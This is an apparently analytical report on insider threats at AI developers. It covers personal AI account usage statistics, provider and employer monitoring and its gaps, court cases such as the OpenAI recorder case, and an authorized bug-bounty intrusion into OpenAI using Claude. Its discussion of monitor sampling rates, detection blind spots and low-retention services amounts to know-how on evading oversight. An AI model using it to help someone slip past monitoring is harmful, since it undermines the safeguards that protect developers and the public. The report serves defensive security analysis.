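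If the frontier moved twice as fast and the lag stayed at six months, the gap would double to 14 points. A constant lag can therefore hide a growing advantage for people with the newest models. AISI's figure is that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a frontier model handles tasks 1.8 times as long as those a model four months behind can handle, and 2.8 times as long as those a model seven months behind can. The lag also looks different depending on which closed model is used for comparison. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched the score of a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but it had 51 points on that index when the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, already had 60.

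For an insider with a particular task in mind, whether an open model is good enough matters more than how far it trails the best closed models. The task stays about as hard unless the employer improves its defences, while open models keep getting better. On current estimates, something that only the best closed models can do today may be possible with a large open model in four to eight months and on a home computer in about a year. If those lags held, faster progress at the frontier wouldn't lengthen the wait, and open models would become able to do more new tasks each month.

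A model that is months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox, which Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. By Epoch's measure, the model was at least six months behind the frontier.

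## Surveys, network data and provider reports on personal AI accounts

A personal AI account is probably the easiest outside help for an employee to get. It takes only an email address and, for the better models, a subscription, whereas running a good model at home takes a suitable computer and some patience. No known public dataset covers staff at AI developers, so the evidence comes from other workplaces, where academics, pollsters and security companies have tried to estimate how often people use AI that their employer doesn't manage.

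Almost all of this use is innocent, and none of the figures measures misuse. They do indicate that a security team would learn little from discovering that an employee has a personal account. In a hypothetical company of 2,000 people where 60% use AI and 40% of those sometimes use a personal account, 480 people would be using one. If one of them were planning a theft, knowing that they all have accounts would not help the team work out which one.

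### Counts from monitored equipment

Employers can buy software that runs on the network or in the browser and records which AI services staff use, and often whether they signed in with a work or a personal account. It records only activity that passes through equipment the employer manages. The companies that sell this software publish most of the figures, and they have an interest in making unmanaged AI look like a large problem.

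Netskope, one of these companies, reports in its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* that the share of AI users at its customers' workplaces who used personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% between October 2024 and October 2025. The share using accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. At the end of the period 9% used both kinds, so about 38% used only personal accounts.

Netskope sells monitoring, so it has little reason to exaggerate a fall in the share of users on personal accounts. This makes the fall more believable, though Netskope can also present it as a sign that controls work. But the number of people using these services tripled in the average organisation that year, which implies that the number on personal accounts rose by roughly 80% even as their share shrank.

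Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) also reports 47%, using data from LayerX, a security company that Akamai recently bought. The figures match by coincidence, because Netskope counted people and LayerX counted conversations. The average user in LayerX's data had 36 conversations, but half of users had 12 or fewer and the top 5% had at least 144. A few heavy users could therefore change LayerX's figure substantially without changing one based on people.

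LayerX also found that 14.4% of the conversations under a work email address used a personal subscription. Including them raises the share of conversations outside company-managed licences to about 55%. The sample is probably large, since LayerX reports in its *Enterprise Browser Extension Security Report 2026* (2026) that its software is on over a million business devices.

Figures for individual products vary much more. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) covers 222 companies in 2025 and relies on a browser extension that identifies which account an employee is using. Personal accounts made up 32% of ChatGPT use, 25% of Gemini use, 58% of Claude use and 61% of Perplexity use. LayerX found that more than 60% of ChatGPT conversations used personal identities. The two companies have different customers and may define use differently, but the gap is too wide to treat either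 ChatGPT figure as typical of workplaces.

Cyberhaven's headline claim that one-third of employees reach AI tools from personal accounts needs even more care. In its own data, only about a third of employees at the average organisation use these tools regularly, so the claim would mean that nearly every regular user had a personal account, which the product figures don't support. Cyberhaven may have restated the ChatGPT figure, which is a share of use, as a share of staff. In its update for the six months to June 2026, Cyberhaven reported that 37.7% of employees now use AI web services, but gave no new figure for personal accounts.

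Security companies count these accounts mostly because they worry about company data leaving. Netskope's average customer recorded 223 incidents a month in which staff sent an AI service something that broke data policy, most often source code. Netskope thinks the true number is higher, since half of organisations have no enforceable data policy for AI services. If an insider sought expert advice by asking general technical questions, those questions would not be counted, because they contain no company data.

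Netskope's finding that 60% of insider incidents involve personal cloud apps has the same limitation. The category includes services such as Google Drive, and the figure describes where files went. It doesn't show whether any insider asked a model for help.

### What the employer's equipment misses

Canale and Soulis (2026) explain in *Detecting Shadow AI* why newer AI tools are harder to spot than a chatbot in a browser. When a program on a laptop contacts an AI service, an employer watching the network sees an encrypted connection, sometimes to an address that unrelated services share. Network monitoring also doesn't cover laptops that are off the corporate network or models that run locally.

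Software on the device can do better. Canale and Soulis built a detector and tried it on a single workstation with 12 artificial AI agents and a set of ordinary programs, including lookalikes that behaved just like the agents but contacted a non-AI service. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone wrongly flagged every lookalike. The detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of them and found each agent in most of its runs. Canale and Soulis consider the test too small to rank detectors. For privacy reasons their tool never reads content, so an employer can learn from it that an AI tool was in use but not what anyone asked it.

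Monitoring on company equipment can't measure AI use on private laptops. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, three participants whose employers had banned generative AI used it on their own machines. Three people are too few to establish a rate, but their cases show how a strict ban could reduce the AI use an employer records by more than it reduces actual use.

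### What employees admit

Surveys can capture AI use on private laptops if people answer honestly. The largest academic survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, 58% of whom intentionally used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. KPMG, which sells advice on AI to businesses, collaborated on the study, but the university team led the design, data collection and analysis.

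Canale and Soulis quote results showing that more employees used free public AI tools (70%) than tools their employer provided (42%). Some used both, since the figures add up to more than 100%. The results also show that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, which could mean using an unapproved tool or putting the wrong document into an approved one.

In the same survey, 61% said they had avoided revealing when they used AI. People may be franker with a university than with a manager, but nobody can check by how much, so the true rate of policy-breaking could well be above 44%. The answers are also getting old, since fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

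Other surveys asked related questions. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* describes an IBM-sponsored poll of American office workers. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a survey by Cybernews, a security news site. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) presents a survey Epoch ran with the pollster Ipsos.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Who was behind it |
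|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | More than 32,000 workers in 47 countries | 44% had used AI against their employer's policies | University of Melbourne, with KPMG |
| IBM | American office workers | 80% use AI in their jobs; 22% rely only on their employer's tools | IBM, which sells AI to businesses |
| Cybernews, in the Journal of Accountancy | More than 1,000 American employees | 59% use unapproved AI tools; 93% among executives and senior managers | Cybernews |
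| Epoch AI | 2,021 American adults, March 2026 | Among employed AI users who pay for their own subscription, 58% use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks | Epoch AI and Ipsos |

Epoch's survey has the best sampling of the American surveys because Ipsos recruits its panel from random postal addresses, so people can't volunteer just because AI interests them. But it didn't ask whether the employer approved, so a freelancer who pays for Claude and an engineer who hides using it from a manager would give the same answer. IBM's figure has a similar problem, since the people outside the 22% could include some who occasionally use a private account with their manager's approval.

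If the Cybernews result for senior staff is accurate, it is important because executives often have wide access and can grant themselves exceptions. But senior staff were probably a small part of the sample of about a thousand, so the 93% figure for them is less certain than the 59% for the whole sample.

Fortune (2025) reports a much larger figure from an MIT study, in which employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. The 90% is a share of companies, so a company with thousands of employees could be counted even if only a few of them regularly used personal tools. The study drew on interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, who were partly describing other people's behaviour.

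Personal accounts probably made up roughly a third to a half of AI use on monitored work equipment in 2025, though this estimate is very uncertain. The surveys suggest that a good deal more takes place where employers can't see it.

It is unclear whether AI developers would be above or below that range. Their staff surely use AI more than most workers do. Even at ordinary companies in Cyberhaven's data, more than 60% of people in engineering departments use it. But AI developers' staff get their own company's models at work, which removes the usual reason for opening a private account. Still, people who build these systems want to know how rival products behave, and their employer may not supply all of them.

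### What a provider knows about its customer

The provider has a much better view than the employer in some ways. It has the text of the conversation, whichever device the customer used, and may keep it for years. But it usually doesn't know where the customer works.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, studied messages from the company's consumer plans, leaving out accounts that employers pay for. They used AI classifiers to label a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations so that no person had to read them. By June 2025 about 27% of messages were for work, down from 47% a year earlier, but the number of work messages had more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day.

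The security company Harmonic reported a very different figure from OpenAI's. TechRadar's *Every organization is pouring money into AI right now* reports that Harmonic found 64.5% of activity on personal and free AI accounts is for work. According to IT Brief, the sample was 1.9 million minutes of use across six AI tools. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Harmonic studied people at work, whereas OpenAI's data also includes their use outside working hours and use by students and retired people. Both figures describe what people do with their personal accounts, not the share of workplace AI use that goes through such accounts.

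For an insider, the more useful part of the OpenAI paper is how the researchers learned users' jobs. Their message counts came with each user's date of first use, country, subscription plan and age band. To compare occupations, they had to add publicly available employment data for a subset of users, and they worked only with broad totals inside a restricted system. They did this to protect privacy, so OpenAI might still be able to identify a customer's employer. But a consumer account can evidently run for years without the provider needing to know who the employer is.

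A provider can sometimes tell where a user works. Some people sign up with a work email address, as LayerX's 14.4% figure shows. Paying customers provide the name on their bank card, which a determined investigator could trace to a job, and users might mention their employer in a chat. But someone at the provider would need a reason to look, and a company that routinely identified customers who worked for its competitors would soon face a privacy scandal.

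### Why one request can look ordinary

Suppose an engineer at one developer asks a rival's chatbot how permissions work on a common type of shared storage. System administrators ask that every day as part of their job, so the provider has no reason to be suspicious unless it knows that this engineer has no work reason to use the storage system. The engineer's employer might know that, but it can't see the question, and neither company has a routine way to learn what the other knows.

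The number of similar questions makes this worse. Chatterji and colleagues put programming at 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. If that share held in June 2025, consumers were sending about 110 million programming messages a day. A detector that wrongly flagged one innocent programming message in 10,000 would raise about 11,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take well over a hundred full-time staff. The provider therefore has to set its detectors to ignore requests that only might be odd and concentrate on those that are dangerous whoever sends them.

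Anthropic's software looks for patterns across a whole account. This method works best on people who misuse a model heavily. An experienced insider might need help with only one or two steps, each with an innocent use, and those requests may never form a pattern.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports on misuse they have stopped. These reports are good evidence that providers investigate and close accounts, but poor evidence of how often a lone employee would be caught, because they omit any misuse the company missed. They also probably lean towards organised groups, which tend to leave more for an investigator to find, such as linked accounts, heavy use and victims who complain.

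### Verified users and services that keep little

Identity checks make the most dangerous kinds of help harder to get anonymously. OpenAI requires extra identification for its strongest cybersecurity features, which ties a user's real name to every question they ask. Users who won't supply it can use only the public version, which refuses some requests.

The application may be the only time a provider learns that a customer works for a rival developer. A security engineer there could probably apply truthfully, since testing a company's defences is a normal reason to want these features. Approval establishes who the customer is and that the job is plausible, but not what they will do with the answers, so a malicious insider with the right job title would pass as easily as an honest colleague. Still, a verified name gives an investigator a much better starting point than a free account does,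 and a person who knows that may decide not to ask.

These checks also don't apply to most questions about programming or system administration, which need no special access. They affect an insider only when the task is hard enough to require that access.

Some services keep little or no record, usually for good reasons. A hospital or law firm, for example, may have a duty not to leave its clients' affairs on someone else's servers. OpenAI offers zero retention to approved business customers, and companies that host open-weight models set their own retention rules. Canale and Soulis also describe aggregators, which resell hundreds of models from many developers through a single connection. The customer's account is with the aggregator, so the model's developer may have no direct relationship with the person asking.

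If a service keeps no record of conversations, nobody can later read what a customer asked, even if safety checks ran at the time. The service will normally still know who paid and roughly how much they used it. That information could support a suspicion that someone was getting help from AI in a particular week, but it could not show whether the help was for a theft or something legitimate. Outsiders also have to take a company's promise to keep no record largely on trust, because customers have no simple way to confirm that it deleted a conversation or never stored one.

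## Court cases and incidents in which insiders used AI tools

Court papers occasionally quote the questions an employee allegedly asked an AI tool, but few such cases are public. The most detailed is that of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested on 9 October 2026 on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not yet proved their account in court.

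### How OpenAI found the recorder

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) states that OpenAI staff found the recorder on about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in a room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. OpenAI used the room for confidential discussions of research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings there. The recorder's contents were encrypted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026), OpenAI recovered no files from its memory card, so it is unclear whether the device captured anything useful.

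Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* attributes the discovery of the device to a security sweep. Other press accounts report only that staff found it. No published account attributes the discovery to an AI log.

Much of the later evidence came from cameras. The room had none in late September, but other cameras in the office had recorded Alfozan nearby that month, eight times according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, or nearly a dozen times according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then installed a camera in the room. The AI records cover the weeks before the installation.

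| Date in 2026 | What prosecutors allege | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September | Alfozan asks an internal AI tool about rooms, calendars and meetings | The tool's records |
| 24 to 30 September | Someone uses a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about audio recorders | The account's records |
| About 28 September | Alfozan plugs in the recorder | Cameras outside the room |
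| 30 September | OpenAI staff find it | The device itself |
| 5 October | Alfozan looks behind the television, and staff find a similar recorder in his unattended bag | The new camera and the bag |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him, three days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia | Travel bookings |

### Questions to OpenAI's internal tool

Prosecutors call the first AI source a productivity tool. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that Alfozan allegedly asked about building addresses, the capacities and calendars of meeting rooms, and the places where executives and outside partners met. According to Kikar HaShabbat, one of the questions was which meetings were being held in a particular room that day.

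Prosecutors gave more details in a later filing. A November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express described the tool as an AI tool for OpenAI employees. According to the report, Alfozan used it to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* adds that he asked about meetings with Humain, the Saudi state's AI company.

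No outside chatbot could have answered these questions, because the answers were inside OpenAI. An employee could presumably have pieced some of them together from calendars and shared folders, so the tool may have saved time more than it supplied new information. The typed questions also left a better record of what someone wanted to know than a log of opened calendars, which would show only where they looked.

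The first of these questions had been in OpenAI's systems for six weeks when staff found the recorder, and nothing published suggests that anyone had noticed them. That isn't surprising, since people often ask where meetings are, and a Saudi engineer might well be curious about his employer's business in Saudi Arabia. A rule that flagged every question about an executive's calendar would mostly flag legitimate questions from executive assistants. A narrower rule that flagged repeated questions about a restricted room from someone with no right to book it would have a better chance, but only if somebody had anticipated this threat and connected the tool's log to the list of people allowed in the room.

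How long the employer keeps the log also matters. If OpenAI had kept its staff's questions for only 30 days, the same period as the log feed it offers business customers, the first two weeks of questions would have been gone by the day the recorder turned up.

### Prompts on the wife's chatbot account

Prosecutors say that between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask about building, hiding and remotely controlling a recording device. According to Anews' *Former OpenAI engineer booked flight to Saudi Arabia before arrest* (2026), the complaint does not accuse her of an offence or allege that she typed the prompts. In a memo of 18 October, described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors said Alfozan had used the account himself.

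Two pieces of evidence tie the account to him. Investigators said it shared several identifiers with his own, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. This might be weak evidence by itself, since married couples often share a home connection and perhaps a computer. Stronger evidence comes from some of the prompts, which Tom's Guide reports included a hardware identifier unique to the recorder that OpenAI found. Whoever typed those prompts evidently knew about that device, but the identifier doesn't establish who typed them.

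The public filings don't name the chatbot's provider, and Tom's Guide points out that they don't establish that it was ChatGPT. The provider's identity affects what other employers can learn from the case. If the provider was another company, OpenAI could not have found the conversations alone, and investigators would normally have needed a legal demand to see them. If it was OpenAI, then OpenAI, as the employer, may have been able to search its own customer records, perhaps even for the recorder's identifier. Few employers could do that, and a company that searched the private chats of its employees' families would need a very good reason.

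It is also unclear how much the chatbot helped. Press accounts describe the prompts but not the answers, so outsiders can't tell whether the model refused any requests or gave good advice. Alfozan may have needed little help, since the board at the centre of the device sells for $24 and he had studied computer science at MIT and worked as an engineer for years. But he may have lacked one particular skill that the chatbot supplied.

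His alleged choices only partly fit the argument from substitution. A careful insider might, as he allegedly did, ask the employer's tool the questions that needed company knowledge and use an account in someone else's name for the rest. But a careful insider would be very unlikely to ask the employer's tool who was meeting in a restricted room, and he may have used his wife's account simply because it was open at home.

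### Nine days from discovery to arrest

On the public evidence, both sets of AI records in the Alfozan case helped investigators work out what had happened once they knew of a problem, but neither set alerted anyone to the problem in the first place. Prosecutors used the internal questions to argue that he had studied the room and its visitors for weeks, and the chatbot prompts to connect him to the device and to the skills needed to make it.

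OpenAI has presented the case partly as a success for its own technology. A spokesperson quoted by The Korea Times said the company identified the employee by using its models to understand the device and where it came from. That may be accurate, but OpenAI hasn't explained what the models did, and it has an obvious interest in crediting them. By its own account, staff already had the recorder when they began using the models.

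The reconstruction was only just fast enough to be useful, because Alfozan had a one-way ticket for 12 October and the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. "Once he leaves, there's no getting him back," the judge said, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). Prosecutors cited the case of Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, who left the country before they could charge him. If OpenAI had found the device two weeks later, good records would have been of limited use to the prosecutors in this case too.

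Prosecutors have not settled on a motive and have suggested that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They say a member of the Saudi royal family was urging him over WhatsApp to join an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. His phone allegedly held photographs of another recorder and of equipment in other meeting rooms, which suggests plans that did not appear in either set of AI records. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

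### The defence and the state of the case

Alfozan faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, though they told the court that more serious charges might follow.

His lawyer at the time, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said that the family had booked the flight beforehand. He also noted that Alfozan had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November, which would be unusual for someone about to flee. Kikar HaShabbat reports that Pernik wanted to examine the government's evidence to establish what had happened and who was responsible. Responsibility for the chatbot prompts could be an important question because the account belonged to someone else.

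On 19 October the judge kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk, although the defence offered $1 million in assets and the Saudi consulate offered to cover bail and promised not to issue him travel documents. His wife and baby had left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought. According to *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome, the defence says the official is her brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem and plans to return. Another of his lawyers, David Rizk, entered the not guilty plea on 6 November. Alfozan was still in custody then, and the court set his next hearing for 17 November.

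### A question asked during the offence

In December 2025, federal prosecutors announced charges against Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, brothers who had worked for a US federal contractor. The prosecutors alleged that after the contractor fired both men in February 2025, Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases holding government information. According to the indictment, about a minute after he deleted a Department of Homeland Security database, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

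In the Alfozan case, the employer had weeks of questions it might have noticed beforehand. Here the question allegedly came after the damage had started, so even a reviewer who read it immediately would have been too late to protect that database. Cutting off both men's access the moment they were dismissed would have protected the databases far better than any log of AI prompts.

The question could still be useful as evidence in court. An engineer may be able to explain a deletion as an accident or a misunderstood instruction, but it is harder to explain why, a minute later, they asked about hiding the traces. The precise timing also implies that investigators obtained a timestamped record. The public charges don't name the tool, so it is unclear whether the employer or an outside provider kept that record.

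### Alerts about uploaded documents

Automated monitoring did detect AI use in an incident that involved no alleged crime. In January 2026 Politico reported that the acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had set off automated security warnings the previous summer by uploading contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents were marked for official use only but weren't classified. He had special permission to use ChatGPT, which the Department of Homeland Security blocked for most of its staff.

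The warnings worked as their designers presumably intended, even for one of the most senior people in the organisation, who was already exempt from the ordinary rule. But they responded to government files being sent to an outside service, and a general technical question contains no such files. The chatbot prompts in the Alfozan case appear to have been general technical questions. No one has reported that they contained company documents, and they may never have crossed OpenAI's network.

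### A rival's model used against OpenAI

None of these cases shows that an AI model supplied expertise the person couldn't have found elsewhere. The best evidence that commercially available AI can help someone attack an AI developer is a July 2026 break-in by outsiders who had permission. Three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees, and from there reached some of OpenAI's internal systems. They did this under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find and report security flaws.

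According to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*, the researchers first tried Claude Opus 4.8, which struggled over several sessions to produce a working exploit. They succeeded after Anthropic released Opus 5. They estimated that the OpenAI hack took the AI agent a few days and the people a few hours. The hack was part of a two-month project that also found flaws in software from Slack, Zoom and Meta. The whole project used less than $3,000 worth of AI processing. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 and says it has fixed the flaws.

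So the task has a capability threshold: a single model release turned a failed attempt into a successful one, at a price an individual could afford. If open-weight models lag by as much as AISI estimated for cyber tasks, a downloadable model might cross it between late 2026 and early 2027, or perhaps later if the work resembles AISI's long network attacks.

The episode supports only limited conclusions. Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* stresses that the researchers directed the operation themselves and that the result depended on their expertise. They are specialists, and an engineer with a grudge but no security background might have failed with the same model. They also used what The Wall Street Journal called a "special version" of Claude, which Anthropic offers to qualified security practitioners. Claude might have refused an ordinary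 subscriber's requests, although a security engineer at an AI developer could probably get the same access as the researchers.

An insider would start from a better position than Hacktron, for whom the hard step was getting in. The researchers reached a repository that held most of OpenAI's code, and five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that anyone there with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have put off would-be thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. An employee who already has access may therefore need an AI model only to make sense of the code, which is much easier than breaking in. OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate, restricted repositories and that this one doesn't contain model weights.

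Anthropic presumably had some record of the researchers' sessions, at least while they were running. Nothing published suggests that anyone discovered the breach through that record. OpenAI thanked the researchers "for contacting us", which implies that it learned of the problem from them. Approved security researchers attacking a company with that company's permission would probably have looked to Anthropic like the use it had approved.

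### Why known cases involve surviving records

| Incident | AI source | Who held a record | What brought it to light | What the AI record was used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, meetings and rooms | Internal AI tool | OpenAI | Staff found the recorder | Reconstruction |
| Alfozan, technical questions | Chatbot account linked to his wife | The unnamed provider | Staff found the recorder | Reconstruction |
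| Akhter brothers | AI tool that the charges don't name | Not public | Presumably the missing databases | Reconstruction |
| ChatGPT uploads | Public ChatGPT, used with permission | The department for its alerts, OpenAI for the chats | Automated alerts | Detection, but of files leaving |
| Hacktron | Claude for approved security practitioners | Presumably Anthropic, and the researchers | The researchers reported it | Neither |

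No one in the table is publicly known to have used a helpful-only model or an open-weight model on a home computer, but malicious insiders may still use them. The public learns of an insider's AI use only if someone discovers the offence, investigators then find a record of the AI use, and prosecutors or journalists mention it. AI use is therefore much more likely to become public when the source leaves records.

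A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 100 malicious insiders get help from AI, 40 from a service that keeps logs and 60 from a model on their own computer. Employers discover half of the offences in each group. Investigators then recover the AI record in 80% of the discovered cases with a log, but in only 5% of the others, where they would have to seize the right computer and find traces on it. That leaves 16 cases known to involve AI from the first group and one or two from the second. Services with logs would account for about 91% of these known cases, although only 40% of the insiders used them.

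Investigators can sometimes find evidence of local AI use. In the Alfozan case, they found electronic parts and photographs when they searched his home and phone, and a similar search of a laptop might reveal a downloaded model and perhaps some saved conversations. But investigators normally need a suspect before they can make such a search, so it can help them reconstruct what happened but hardly helps them detect it.

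Internal models could also be missing from the table because an employer that catches someone misusing one may dismiss them quietly instead of going to court, particularly if a trial would expose its unreleased work. And many insiders may need no AI help. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. Reuters mentions no AI assistance in his case. He may have used none, or investigators may not have thought to look for it in 2024, when the FBI arrested him.

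## Which insider controls reach which source

Employers designed most insider controls to protect files, machines and rooms. Few can detect someone asking for advice, unless the person asks on a company system. Locks on the model weights don't record advice, but they make theft harder wherever the advice came from. An employer can therefore monitor the source of help, protect what an insider might steal or damage, or do both.

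### General guidance on insiders

The US government's main rules are the National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards of 2012, which apply to federal agencies that handle classified information. Each agency must monitor what people do on classified networks, combine security, personnel and counterintelligence records, and train staff to report worrying behaviour. Companies cleared for classified work have similar duties, which could cover an AI developer's classified work but not its ordinary commercial research.

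The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a much broader catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. It is mandatory for federal systems, and any company can use it. Its controls include giving people only the access their jobs require, letting only approved software run, reviewing audit logs, and setting up an insider-threat team drawn from several departments. The CERT guide, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, is based on real insider cases. Its first recommendation is to know and protect the organisation's critical assets.

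The 2012 standards and the 2022 edition of the CERT guide both predate ChatGPT. They concern what people do with an organisation's systems and data, and how they behave at work. They largely leave out what an employee learns at home from a book or a chatbot.

In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, published a scale of five security levels for model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models, quotes RAND's definition of level 3 as a system that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the institutions best at cyberattacks, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. The scale measures protection against the theft of weights, so a company could score well on it and still not know that an employee had asked a helpful-only model how to attack someone else.

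### What an employer can learn from each control

Access limits are the most direct way to keep an employee away from a helpful-only model, but a company first has to know which internal models it has. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds besides helpful-only versions, including models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave and versions made more permissive for cybersecurity work. Some are small research projects that nobody plans to release, so they may never go through the evaluations that a company bases its security decisions on. The essay recommends an automatic first check on every internal model.

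Logs cover the people who do have access, but how quickly they help depends on how much of them anyone reads. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitors sampled 25% of one kind of internal traffic and 0.2% of another in the period to July 2026. If each exchange has an independent chance r of being in the sample, the chance that a monitor reads at least one of n exchanges is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

In a conversation of 20 exchanges, the chance that the monitor checks at least one is more than 99% at the higher rate and about 4% at the lower one. The monitor must then identify the exchange as misuse by a person. These rates may be out of date, since Anthropic said at the end of August that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents.

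A small sample can also miss patterns. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks made through compromised customer accounts only by looking across many requests over time, and it would probably have to do the same with staff.

On managed devices, an employer can use binary allowlisting to block any program it hasn't approved, which can stop an employee from installing software that runs an open-weight model. Allowlisting doesn't stop them from opening a chatbot in an approved browser. For that, the employer needs network filtering or software that identifies which account someone is using. Data loss prevention (DLP) software can raise an alert when company files leave the company, but not when someone asks a chatbot a general question.

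An employer has more control over company clusters because it owns the machines and can decide what they connect to. Anthropic blocks all outbound traffic from its clusters by default and has expanded its monitoring of activity on individual machines. Both measures mainly protect weights and training systems, though the monitoring could also detect someone running an outside model. The company would need to log that model's prompts separately to learn what anyone had asked it.

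US intelligence agencies restrict phones and other portable electronics where staff handle the most sensitive classified material, and an AI developer could do the same where people work with weights or discuss unreleased research. This would keep cameras, recorders and private chatbot accounts out of those rooms, but it would not affect what employees do at home. In 2024, Anthropic planned to sweep its premises regularly for hidden surveillance devices. A sweep of this kind reportedly found the recorder at OpenAI.

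Vetting and reports from colleagues focus on the person, so in principle they can help whichever model the person uses, but the evidence for them is thin. Martin and Mercer (*I'm Sorry Dave*, 2025) call personnel security an immature field in which many customary practices have little empirical support. They think the insiders who can do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a foreign intelligence agency. These insiders are presumably also the best prepared for vetting.

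Reports from people sometimes catch misuse that monitoring has missed. According to The Next Web, an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to the contractors who had been using its models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. But AI may weaken this control too, since an insider can ask a chatbot an odd technical question instead of asking a colleague who might report it.

### Sophisticated insiders and company security standards

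Anthropic put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the standard is meant to make the company's models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to protect their weights from theft. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of people the theft protections had to stop. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

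Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider, regardless of skill, as one who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore leaves out many of the people best placed to steal the weights, including some who know little about security. Readers have argued about whether the definition includes staff at cloud companies who can physically reach the machines.

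An employee without that access is still in scope, even if an AI model gives them new skills. As models improve, Anthropic will have to defend against more capable people to meet the same written standard.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so the company doesn't claim its protections would stop one. However, in October 2024 it published non-binding plans for controls on insiders, including a structured insider-threat programme, several clearance levels, temporary access to weights with an employee's approval, and security exercises that simulate an insider. It said that many of the planned measures were already in place.

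Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but did not bring these insiders back under a binding standard. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but its tougher test for malicious employees with maximal access is only a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic promises to apply its industry recommendations to itself in some circumstances. If it had clear evidence that it alone had, or would soon have, a model that could automate AI research, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

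According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes ASL-3 as protection against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. ASL-3 still doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar of protecting against them. It is better placed to judge its own security than its competitors'.

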